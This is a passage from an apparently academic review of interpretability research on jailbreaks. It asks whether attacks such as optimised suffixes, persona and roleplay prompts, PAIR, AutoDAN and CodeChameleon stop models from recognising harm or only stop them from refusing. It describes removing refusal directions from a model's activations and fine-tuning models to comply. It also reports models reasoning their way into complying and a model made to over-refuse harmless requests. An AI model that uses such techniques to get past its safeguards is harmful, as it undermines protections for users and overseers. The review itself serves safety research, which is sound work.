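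Gondil also reports that d′ falls sharply for requests that a model refuses only some of the time, for example from 1.78 to 0.51 in GPT-5.2. This result is less reliable. Each request came in three wordings, so most refusal rates could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. (This also largely explains why almost none fell between 40% and 60%.) The group of requests that a model refused less than 20% of the time can therefore contain hardly any refusals, so the hit rate used to calculate the 1.78 is based on very little data.

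### Whether the question restores recognition

A judging prompt changes the model's task and may restore recognition of harm that was absent while the model was answering. Ding and colleagues found evidence consistent with this. They recorded three models' final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt and projected them onto two dimensions. A line separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones. Jailbreak prompts shifted towards the harmless side when the model was about to answer them, and back towards the harmful side when the prompt included an instruction to judge.

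However, the model chooses the first word of its reply from this state, so the activations would differ between a model about to refuse and one about to comply even if both had registered the harm equally well while reading the request. The drift is therefore as compatible with transmission loss as with blindness.

The same paper measured which words mattered most to the output by deleting tokens one at a time. When Gemma and Qwen answered, the 15 most influential tokens included 16% of the harmful request's words, compared with 33% when they judged. For Llama, the figures were 21% and 30%. The harmful words clearly had less influence on the answers, but some difference would be expected anyway because an answer also has to follow the wrapper's instructions about format and style. The judging prompt also wasn't neutral, because it supplied a refusal sentence. In the paper's examples, the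 influential tokens during judging include "cannot" and "assist", which appear in that sentence.

The position of the question matters as well. Because attention only carries information forwards, a question placed after the wrapped request leaves the activations at the request exactly as they were in the answering run, provided that everything before it is the same. A question placed first can change how the model processes every word that follows. Ding and colleagues put their judging instruction first. A correct verdict is better evidence when the question comes last, although the model may still do the work of recognising the harm only after reading the question. (Researchers also use yes/no harm questions to see what changes when they edit a model's activations.)

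### Judging before answering as a defence

Ding and colleagues used the gap to build a defence called SAGE, a prompt that tells the model to check each request for harmful content, including harm hidden in an innocent-looking task, and to refuse if it finds any and help otherwise. The model doesn't write out its verdict. Averaged over seven attacks, SAGE cut the attacks' success rate from 74% to 5% in Gemma-2-9B, from 67% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 57% to 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker.

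That way of counting distorts one of the paper's conclusions. When the researchers kept the instruction to analyse the request but removed the rule about what to do next, two attacks on Gemma had a success rate of 87%, compared with 98% for no defence and 0% for the full prompt. They infer that the model's ability to judge does not by itself produce safe answers. But asking for the analysis alone made Gemma's replies much less harmful. Their average harmfulness, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5, fell from 4.45 with no defence to 2.05. On one of the two attacks, which disguises requests as code, the recorded success rate was 86% but the average harmfulness was only 1.16. Most of those "successes" must have been nearly harmless replies that contained no refusal phrase.

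SAGE lowered the three models' scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge by at most three percentage points. Those questions are plainly harmless, and the study did not include harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. The results therefore don't show whether SAGE helps the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just makes them refuse more of everything that looks like a jailbreak.

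### Harm recognised in the model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can look for recognition of harm in the same run as the harmful answer, instead of asking the model in a separate prompt. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) did this for roleplay in *Knowing-but-Doing*. They paired each of 80 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, with five harmful tasks and rewrote the tasks as scenes for that character. Another model then read the reasoning and marked whether it identified the request as harmful.

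In the villain scenes, DeepSeek-V3.2 identified the harm 63.6% of the time and complied 83.8% of the time. The figures were 66.0% and 86.0% for Qwen3-32B, and 54.1% and 73.5% for Qwen3-8B. The paper gives recognition rates for all villain scenes, not only those where the model complied, but both rates are high enough that the model must have done both in some scenes. At least 57% of DeepSeek's harmful answers, 60% of Qwen3-32B's and 38% of Qwen3-8B's must have followed reasoning that acknowledged the harm. In these cases the model recognised the harm at some point before complying, so it was not completely blind to it. In the remaining cases the reasoning may never have mentioned harm, either because the model was blind to it or because it recognised the harm without writing that down.

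GPT-OSS-20B behaved differently. It identified the harm in 92.9% of the villain scenes and complied in only 4.0%.

Qin and colleagues also state that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the reasoning identifies the harm and then justifies compliance, usually on the grounds that the model has to stay in character. The 92% figure contradicts their own recognition rates, which allow at most about 76%. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which a judge that saw only the reasoning predicted, with 93.5% agreement, whether the model would comply. This shows that the reasoning contains information about the decision. But the sentence acknowledging the harm may not reflect the internal state that governs refusal, and the paper itself treats the reasoning as a proxy for that state.

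The model's state can also change between the acknowledgement and the answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied reasoning models that complied with harmful requests without an attack prompt, because of further training on mathematics or code. The models gave harmful answers to 60–95% of the requests in a standard test set, but correctly classified 95–99% of the same requests as unsafe when the researchers appended a question about safety. This set had no harmless requests either. In one example, which the paper analyses sentence by sentence, the model's reasoning first acknowledged the ethical problem and then supplied innocent motives for the user, such as curiosity or research. The internal reading of harm weakened as it did so. A verdict obtained in a fresh conversation, before any such reasoning, could therefore be correct about the request but misrepresent the model's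 state when it began to answer.

### Models altered to comply

Jailbreak prompts change the input text but not the model's weights. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) studied the reverse case by giving plain requests to models with altered weights. They altered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the refusal direction. All the altered models scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance.

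The researchers then had each model rate harmful requests instead of answering them. The model rated how far each request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. To avoid problems with badly formatted replies, the researchers took the ratings from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. After reinforcement learning, Qwen and Llama both gave ratings close to those of the original models. After fine-tuning, both models' ratings collapsed. Abliteration lowered the ratings somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

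The reinforcement learning result is the clearest evidence that a model's verdict on a request doesn't have to reflect whatever governs its refusal, since the training reversed the behaviour and left the verdict almost unchanged. It doesn't show that a jailbreak prompt has the same effect, because a prompt could disguise the request itself, which none of these alterations did. The closest evidence for prompts is the earlier work that Chowdhury and colleagues cite, in which some jailbreaks weakened refusal without reversing the model's judgements of harm.

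The collapse after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Fine-tuned Llama's score on a school mathematics test fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and its instruction-following score fell from 60.3% to 23.6%. A model this impaired may be unable to do the rating task even if it still recognizes harm. The fine-tuning also used a much higher learning rate than the reinforcement learning, so the damage may come from the training settings rather than the method.

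Kabir and Tiganj argue that the surviving judgements still affect behaviour, because the models trained with reinforcement learning became safer when told to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 in Llama. Fine-tuned Qwen, whose judgements had collapsed, improved only from 4.8 to 4.1, which fits their explanation. But the explanation doesn't account for fine-tuned Llama, whose judgements had also collapsed. Its average harmfulness fell from 4.9 to 2.5, as large an improvement as in the Llama trained with reinforcement learning.

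Asking the models about themselves was less informative than asking them about the request. In the paper's sample responses, most of the altered Qwen models rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. The original Llama and the version trained to comply both described themselves as more likely than a typical assistant to help with harmful requests.

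## Reading harmfulness and refusal from activations

Asking a model whether a request is harmful takes a separate prompt, and its answer may not match the model's internal state when it responded to the request. With access to the weights, an experimenter can read that state from the activations in the same run that produced the harmful answer. The standard method scores each prompt by how far its activations lie along a harmfulness or refusal direction. The score can be hard to interpret because harmful and harmless requests differ in several ways at once, and it may reflect any of them.

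### Extracting a direction and scoring a prompt

Most later work follows the procedure of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*:

1. Collect 128 harmful requests from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.
2. Run the model on each request and record the residual stream at every layer, for each template token between the request and the answer.
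3. At each layer and token, average the activations over the harmful requests and, separately, over the harmless ones.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives one candidate direction, r, per layer and token.
5. Test the candidates on 32 further requests of each kind. Keep the one that best stops refusals when removed and causes them when added, while changing little else.

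To score a prompt, the experimenter takes its activations h at the same layer and token and multiplies them by r̂, which is r scaled to length one:

s = h · r̂

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 5) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, −3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.8, −0.6). A new prompt with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The harmful average scores 2.8 and the harmless average −2.2. The midpoint between them is 0.3, so the new prompt is on the harmful side. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the calculation is the same.

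These scores also give a d′ and an AUROC for the activations themselves. Neither depends on the model refusing, so both still work for attacks that reduce refusal rates to zero.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all since superseded. To remove the direction, they subtracted the part along r̂ from every activation, at all layers and tokens. (In the example, this turns (3, 2) into (2.04, 2.72), which scores zero.) Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding r at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

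Removing the direction changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. But it did not always disable refusal. On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

The same paper includes an early measurement of how a jailbreak changes a model's activations. The researchers found one optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and appended it to 128 harmful requests, using random suffixes of the same length as a control. Just before the answer, activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, they looked much like activations on harmless requests. Attention heads carry information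 between tokens, and the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues note that they tested only one model and one suffix.

A failure to turn recognised harm into refusal explains the result better than a failure to recognise harm. A suffix can't change the activations on the request before it, so any evidence of harm in those activations remains, although part of the recognition may happen at later tokens.

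### Harm, refusal or both

A chat model refuses most of the harmful requests in these sets and answers most of the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations reflects both the harm in the request and the model's decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by its effect on refusal and named it for that effect, but they concede that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or no simple concept.

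Other researchers have used the same calculation but described the result as harmfulness. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, call the difference a harmfulness direction when they describe how attackers can suppress it. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, selects a refusal direction by Arditi and colleagues' method and uses each prompt's position along it as a "harmfulness score".

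If a direction called "harmfulness" mainly encodes the decision whether to refuse, its score will fall whenever a jailbreak succeeds, because the model is about to comply. An experimenter who mistakes the score for a measure of harm would then conclude that every successful jailbreak blinds the model to harm.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models at two tokens, the last one of the user's request and the last one of the whole prompt, just before the answer. They had noticed that models refused much less often without the template tokens that normally follow the request, which suggested that the refusal might form at those tokens.

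They sorted plain requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones formed two reference clusters. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. The table shows which cluster each kind of mistake was closer to.

| Mistake | At the end of the request | Just before the answer |
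|---|---|---|
| Harmful request accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request therefore grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those just before the answer grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the last token of the request was the only one where activations for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

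The summary also raises the objection that the activations just before the answer might still encode harm if the model had misjudged these requests, which would explain why it handled them wrongly. Clustering alone can't rule this out.

Zhao and colleagues then used the distances to calculate what they call belief scores. A prompt's harmfulness belief is how much closer its activation at the end of the request is to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. Its refusal belief is the same measure taken just before the answer. They scored jailbreaks that used suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. Refusal belief was negative overall, but harmfulness belief remained high for some of the prompts.

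It is less certain how much harm information survived. The July 2025 abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* says that certain jailbreaks lower the refusal signal "without reversing" the model's belief that a request is harmful, but the conference abstract says "without suppressing". A harmfulness score can fall a long way without changing sign, so the model could have lost much of its sensitivity to harm even if its belief did not reverse. The paper also compared the jailbreaks with plain harmful requests that the model refused. Without harmless requests in the same wrappers, a high score could mean that the wrapper itself looks harmful.

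Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness reading from their activations barely changed. Kabir and Tiganj, by contrast, found that models' stated ratings of harm collapsed after similar training. Both results could hold if the fine-tuned models still represent harmfulness internally but can't report it.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals whether the two directions have different meanings.

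The reply inversion task reverses the usual link between harm and negative words. The researchers appended a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and instructed the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They then edited the activations.

| Request | Unedited answer | Harmfulness direction edited | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
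| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

(The project page's description of the task gives the expected answers the wrong way round.)

These results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction encodes something other than refusal. A direction that only promoted refusing words would produce "No" when added, but this one produced "Certainly". On ordinary requests it causes refusals, so it isn't a general push towards agreement either.

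The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues infer that adding this direction doesn't reverse the model's judgement of harm, because the model still answers "No" on harmless requests. However, a push towards refusing words would also produce "No", and could hide a change in judgement. On harmful requests, adding the direction changed the answer to "No". Taken literally, this answer calls a harmful request harmless, but the direction more likely promotes the word "No" whatever the question.

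In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether "refusal rate" in this task meant the rate of "No" answers, since elsewhere it meant the rate of stock refusal phrases. The reader argued that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it, so the direction had failed to produce a real refusal. One of the researchers confirmed that the measure was the "No" rate and said that the direction is named for its function of eliciting words that mean refusal in the given context. Whether models also have a broader concept of declining to answer remained open. The researcher expected mixed results if the model were not told to choose between "No" and "Certainly", with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining.

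If the direction mainly predicts the answer's opening words, an attack that dictates those words will lower the refusal score regardless of how the model processed the request's harmfulness.

### Choosing the position and layer

Whether a jailbreak appears to blind a model to harm can depend on which token's activations are measured. In Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay study, activations for harmful and harmless requests stayed well separated at the request but not at the position where the answer starts. Measured only at the answer-start position, the attack would have appeared to blind the model to harm almost completely.

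"The end of the request" is also ambiguous once a wrapper adds text. It could mean the last word of the original request or the end of the user's whole message. An appended suffix can change a reading taken at the end of the message, but not one taken at the last word of the original request. If harm recognition is measured at that earlier point, its survival isn't evidence about the attack's effect. A study should state which token it used and whether the wrapper's text comes before or after it.

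The choice of layer also matters. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, found them nearly at right angles at the layer where they were most distinct, but collapsed onto a single axis at other layers. Where the directions share an axis, the harmfulness and refusal readings can't disagree, so comparing them would never reveal transmission loss.

The best layer for controlling refusal may be a poor one for measuring it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models with the same training data and safety training but separate pretraining runs. For each pair, they checked whether the model with the higher refusal score on a prompt also refused that prompt more often. The correlation was 0.31 at the second-to-last token in layer 11, which they had chosen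 with Arditi and colleagues' selection tests, and 0.58 at the last token in layer 13. The selection procedure could not have picked layer 13 because it excludes roughly the last fifth of the layers.

With so many combinations of layer and token, an experimenter could probably find one to support any conclusion. It is safer to choose the layer and token using plain prompts and fix them before looking at the wrapped ones. Chang and colleagues found layer 13 in an exploratory analysis, then preregistered it and confirmed the result on new models.

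The direction also has to come from the same model or a closely related one. In Chang and colleagues' study, refusal directions from separately pretrained models were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of −0.02, while directions from two models built on the same pretraining run had an average cosine of 0.95. Probes can transfer within a model family even when the directions differ more than this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes trained on base models kept a similar AUROC on chat and reasoning models derived from them, although the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

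### Contrast sets and the last-token problem

The direction reflects any consistent difference between the harmful and harmless requests, including differences unrelated to harm. For example, Chang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, following Zhao and colleagues, in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variation in the scores. In the other four, it explained 3–5%.

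The probable cause was punctuation. Of the harmful requests used to compute the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The direction may therefore have mostly separated requests by whether they ended in a word. It also looked extremely reliable, because scores from separately pretrained models correlated at about 0.99 in 21 of the 25 data mixtures.

This problem could make a jailbreak wrongly appear either to blind the model to harm or to leave its recognition of harm intact. If the wrapper adds its own text after the request and the experimenter reads activations at the final token of the message, every prompt ends the same way. A score based on endings would then stop separating harmful from harmless requests, and the model would seem blind to harm. If the experimenter instead reads activations at the last token of the original request, the ending is unchanged,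 so the model would seem to recognize harm even if the wrapper had destroyed that ability.

Zhao and colleagues' clustering result may have the same problem. Accepted and refused harmful requests from the same test sets could cluster together because they are written in the same style. The results of the reply inversion task are harder to explain this way, since there is no obvious reason why a direction for punctuation would make a model change its answer about harm. Chang and colleagues used small models, so their result doesn't show that the larger models in Zhao and colleagues' study had the same problem.

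The experimenter can control for the final token by giving harmful and harmless requests the same endings before computing the direction, or by subtracting the average score for each final token afterwards. When Chang and colleagues subtracted these averages, the correlation between separately pretrained models fell from about 0.99 to 0.74, so the models still shared some other signal, though what it represents is unknown. The refusal direction's correlation with differences in refusal stayed at 0.58 after the same correction to both the scores and the refusal rates.

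Probes can also respond to harmful-sounding vocabulary rather than harm itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested whether harm probes detect more than a prompt's wording. The probes clearly outperformed a words-only method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set, where they flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of the open OLMo models, likewise warns that a high AUROC on data resembling the training set can come from superficial cues in wording or structure.

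A better contrast set includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Before the Last Token* (2026), a study of why probes miss jailbreaks, computes one of its directions by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones from XSTest. The set should also cover the kinds of harm in the jailbreak experiment, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories. A direction computed from requests about weapons might miss requests about fraud even without a jailbreak wrapper.

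### Probes trained on plain and wrapped requests

A probe trained on plain requests can do badly on wrapped ones even when the model retains information about harm, because the wrapper may shift every score by the same amount. In the two-number example, the cut-off between harmful and harmless was 0.3. If a wrapper lowers all scores by 3, the harmful average becomes −0.2 and the harmless average −5.2. The harmful average is now below the old cut-off, although the gap between the two averages is still 5.

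To allow for this, the experimenter should compare harmful and harmless requests inside the same wrapper, using AUROC or d′ instead of accuracy at the old cut-off. Such shifts also occur without jailbreaks. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a cut-off set on one dataset did not transfer to another. The shift can also be in the opposite direction, as when the harm detector described earlier fired on most wrapped harmless requests.

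Even when the groups are compared inside the wrapper, the wrapper may change the direction along which harmful and harmless requests differ, so the plain probe can miss information that is still there. *Before the Last Token* examined jailbreaks that such a probe caught or missed at the final token of the prompt. The caught jailbreaks still lay relatively far along the plain harmful-versus-harmless direction, while the missed ones had moved away from it. The paper interprets this as the wrapper making the relevant information less visible to the probe. Probes that read more of the prompt did not reliably detect more jailbreaks.

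Retraining the probe on wrapped examples, both harmful and harmless, can correct for a shift or a change of direction. If the retrained probe still fails with plenty of data, the information is probably missing from that layer and token, at least in a form that a simple classifier can read. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. The words of the request are still in the prompt, so a probe with thousands of inputs can learn which topics tend to be harmful even if the model has not recognised the harm. Using harmful and harmless requests on matched topics reduces this risk, as does testing on requests and wrappers that were not in the training data.

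Results are hardest to interpret when a probe trained on plain requests fails on jailbroken ones but a retrained probe succeeds. The later layers may have learned to trigger refusal only when harm is represented in its usual form, so the changed form could explain the jailbreak. Just as plausibly, those layers can process the new form and the jailbreak works for some other reason. Only editing the activations and checking whether refusal changes can distinguish these explanations.

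### More than one refusal direction

A model may have several refusal directions, which further complicates reading refusal from its activations. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for these directions by optimisation instead of averaging. Their algorithm adjusts a direction until removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to cones, regions containing every positive combination of a few basic directions. In all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions controlled refusal, though less reliably as dimensions were added.

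Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the standard difference-of-averages direction, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. The low cosine between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 therefore doesn't show that the two signals work separately. The researchers proposed a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the standard direction.

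Prompts can affect these extra directions. The researchers optimised suffixes both to suppress one of them and to elicit a harmful answer, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A jailbreak could therefore work partly through a direction that the standard refusal reading does not measure.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

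Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. With any one of them added, Gemma-2-9B refused 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a safety warning or a statement that the model is not human. They therefore seem to act as a single control for the criterion, although such high refusal rates would make any differences in sensitivity hard to see. Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects to a core of shared features, which they found with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler components.

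Removing the directions revealed larger differences. On a pooled test set, removing a direction computed from all 11 categories undid 70–87% of the refusals in the three models. Most single-category directions undid far fewer, and in Gemma none undid more than 14%. The paper also says that removing the main safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled set, where removing it undid only 2–14% of refusals. A jailbreak test should at least use a refusal direction computed from the same kinds of request as the attack. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the model refuses those requests along a different direction.

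## Comparing harm readings with and without a jailbreak

If a jailbreak blinds a model to harm, a harm reading taken from the model's activations should be lower with the jailbreak than without it. Studies making this comparison seem to disagree. The earliest found that harmful and harmless instructions stayed well separated under two attacks. Two larger studies found that most successful attacks shift the readings for harmful requests towards the harmless side. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where in the prompt the researchers took the reading and what they compared it with.

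### Vicuna under two attacks

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, tested whether a jailbroken model complies because it represents the request as safe. To find a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, they paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench with 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and took the main axis along which the paired activations differed. This direction classified over 90% of new instructions correctly.

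They then applied two attacks, one that dictates the opening words of the answer and one that appends an optimised suffix. Accuracy stayed above 90% under both, so they concluded that Vicuna complied for some reason other than a failure to detect harm.

The paper also reports how Vicuna responded to 250 harmful and 250 harmless instructions in each condition, which is enough to calculate d′, c and λ.

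| Condition | Harmful instructions refused | Harmless instructions not followed | d′ | c | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 6% | 3.88 | −0.39 | 1.55 |
| Dictated opening | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 | 2.05 |
| Optimised suffix | 16% | 2% | 1.06 | 1.52 | 2.05 |

Taken at face value, these results show that the suffix removed most of the sensitivity to harm from Vicuna's refusals but not from its activations. The classifier's 90% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.6 if it judged each instruction separately, or 1.8 if it picked the harmful instruction from a pair. Both values are well above the d′ of 1.06 for refusals, and that gap would suggest transmission loss.

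However, the 2% may include harmless instructions that Vicuna failed to follow for reasons other than refusal. If the true false-alarm rate was close to zero, a shifted threshold could explain the figures just as well. Another of the paper's experiments supports this. When Zou and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations on every prompt, Vicuna refused 81% of the harmful instructions with the suffix and failed to follow 8% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of 2.28. Adding the same direction to every prompt should act much like lowering the threshold and leave d′ unchanged, so the d′ of 1.06 was probably too low. A model blind to harm could not have become this selective unless it was responding to some other difference between the two sets of instructions.

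The prompts also differed in style and in how familiar they were to Vicuna. AdvBench consists of short commands, while ShareGPT contains whatever people asked ChatGPT, and Vicuna's developers had trained the model on ShareGPT conversations. The direction could partly reflect these differences, which neither attack would change. The figure could also have fallen from, say, 99% to 91% while staying "over 90%" in every condition.

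Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites it as showing that the model represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. But the 90% is the accuracy over harmful and harmless instructions together, and Zou and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for successful attacks.

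### Lower readings across 26 attacks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extended the comparison to 26 attack types and 352 harmful requests. They took most of the attacks from Wei and colleagues' collection but left out Base64, a second cipher, and attacks that need a system prompt or several turns. Their main analysis used four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They used three Llama models with stronger safety training as a further check.

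The researchers used a better-matched contrast set than the Vicuna study did. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one, keeping as many of the words as possible. They then averaged the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless versions at the end-of-instruction tag, the template marker that closes the user's turn, and scored prompts by cosine similarity to the resulting direction.

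For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the similarity rose steeply towards the end of the instruction. When a jailbreak succeeded, the similarity at that point was lower in all seven models. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

The size of the drop did not track how often an attack worked. Two attacks that bury the request among harmless writing tasks tended to produce the largest drops. One of these succeeded on 64–79% of requests in the four main models, and the other on only 30–63%. By contrast, a persona attack called evil_confidant succeeded on 96% of requests in Qwen with a comparatively small drop. (The paper's results table gives 96.02% and its text 96.88%.)

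Part of this mismatch may arise because Ball and colleagues averaged the readings over successful attempts only. If a model complies whenever its harm reading falls below a certain level, an attack that achieves this 30% of the time could show the same average drop as one that achieves it 95% of the time, because the average leaves out the failures. This explanation doesn't apply to evil_confidant on Qwen, because that attack hardly ever failed. Either a small drop was enough to stop Qwen refusing, or the attack worked mainly in some other way. Ball and colleagues suggest two other ways, both from Wei and colleagues. The model may recognise the harm without this triggering a refusal, or its training to follow instructions may outweigh its safety training.

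The drops are also hard to interpret as blindness. The study didn't test harmless requests in the same wrappers, so its results can't distinguish a wrapper that hides the harm from one that lowers every reading equally. In the two attacks with the largest drops, a harmless task also follows the harmful request. That task could lower the reading at the end of the instruction even if the model had fully registered the harm a few lines earlier.

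Cosine similarity adds another complication, because it depends on everything else in the activation. An activation of length 4 that scores 2 along the harmfulness direction has a cosine of 0.5. If the wrapper adds unrelated content that increases the length to 5, the cosine falls to 0.4 although the score is still 2. (This dilution might still matter to the model, since each layer rescales the activations before using them.)

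### What the attacks have in common

Ball and colleagues also tested whether different attacks change the activations in the same way. They measured activations at the end-of-instruction tag in a middle layer and, for each effective attack, averaged the difference between the wrapped and plain versions of 282 requests. They call this average difference a jailbreak vector. Within each of the four main models, the vectors for different attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66.

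They then took prompts that had jailbroken the model and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. A vector from one attack usually stopped the others too, even when one attack was a readable persona and the other a meaningless suffix. The researchers repeated the test with the harmfulness direction removed from each vector to find out how much of the effect came from restoring the harm reading. The table shows the share of previously successful attacks that still worked.

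| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without harmfulness direction | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In the Vicuna models, removing the harmfulness direction cost the vectors about 70% of their advantage over a random vector. In Qwen it cost them about half, and in MPT almost nothing. The Llama models also showed a loss, though with at most 50 test prompts each. (The summary table gives Llama 3 8B the same 35% as Llama 3.2 3B, apparently by mistake, since the detailed results average about 19%.)

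Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism shared by most of these attacks, but not the only one. Transfer between attacks does occur, but it is weak evidence that they hide harm in the same way. All the effective attacks move the model from being about to refuse to being about to comply, so the difference between wrapped and plain activations just before the answer should include that shift, whatever caused it. Subtracting one attack's difference would then restore refusal under another, even if one had hidden the harm and the other had raised the threshold.

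Ball and colleagues built one control vector from requests translated into Italian, an attack that seldom works, and found it less similar to the other vectors. An attack that leaves the model refusing would produce a vector without the shift to compliance, so this result fits both explanations.

The harmfulness direction also looks partly like a refusal direction, since adding it made the models refuse harmless questions, such as where to find a gardening community. Subtracting jailbreak vectors may similarly have made the models refuse more of everything. The researchers tested for side effects with general-knowledge questions, where accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in Vicuna and MPT, 5 points in Llama and 16 points in Qwen. But models seldom refuse such questions, so this test could miss a general rise in refusals.

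*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) found less in common between attacks. Its probes accurately predicted jailbreak success for the kinds of attack they were trained on but transferred poorly to other kinds. Non-linear probes also gave more reliable control over compliance than linear ones. Both studies could be right, because successful attacks may put the model in a similar state just before it answers even though different features of the prompt lead to that state.

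### Which attacks look safe to a probe

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tracked harm readings through the layers of Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B, and Vicuna-1.5 7B and 13B. They trained three types of probe on 200 AdvBench requests, each paired with a safe version written by GPT-4. The first learned a linear boundary between the two groups, the second compared distances to the groups' centres, and the third used the main axis of variation. All three read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-2 7B, they all approached 99% accuracy on held-out requests without a jailbreak from about the tenth layer.

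The researchers then applied the probes to seven attacks. Besides ReNeLLM and DeepInception, these were:

- CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a programming problem.
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.
- AutoDAN, which evolves persona prompts by repeated selection.
- GPTFuzz, which generates variations on existing jailbreak templates.
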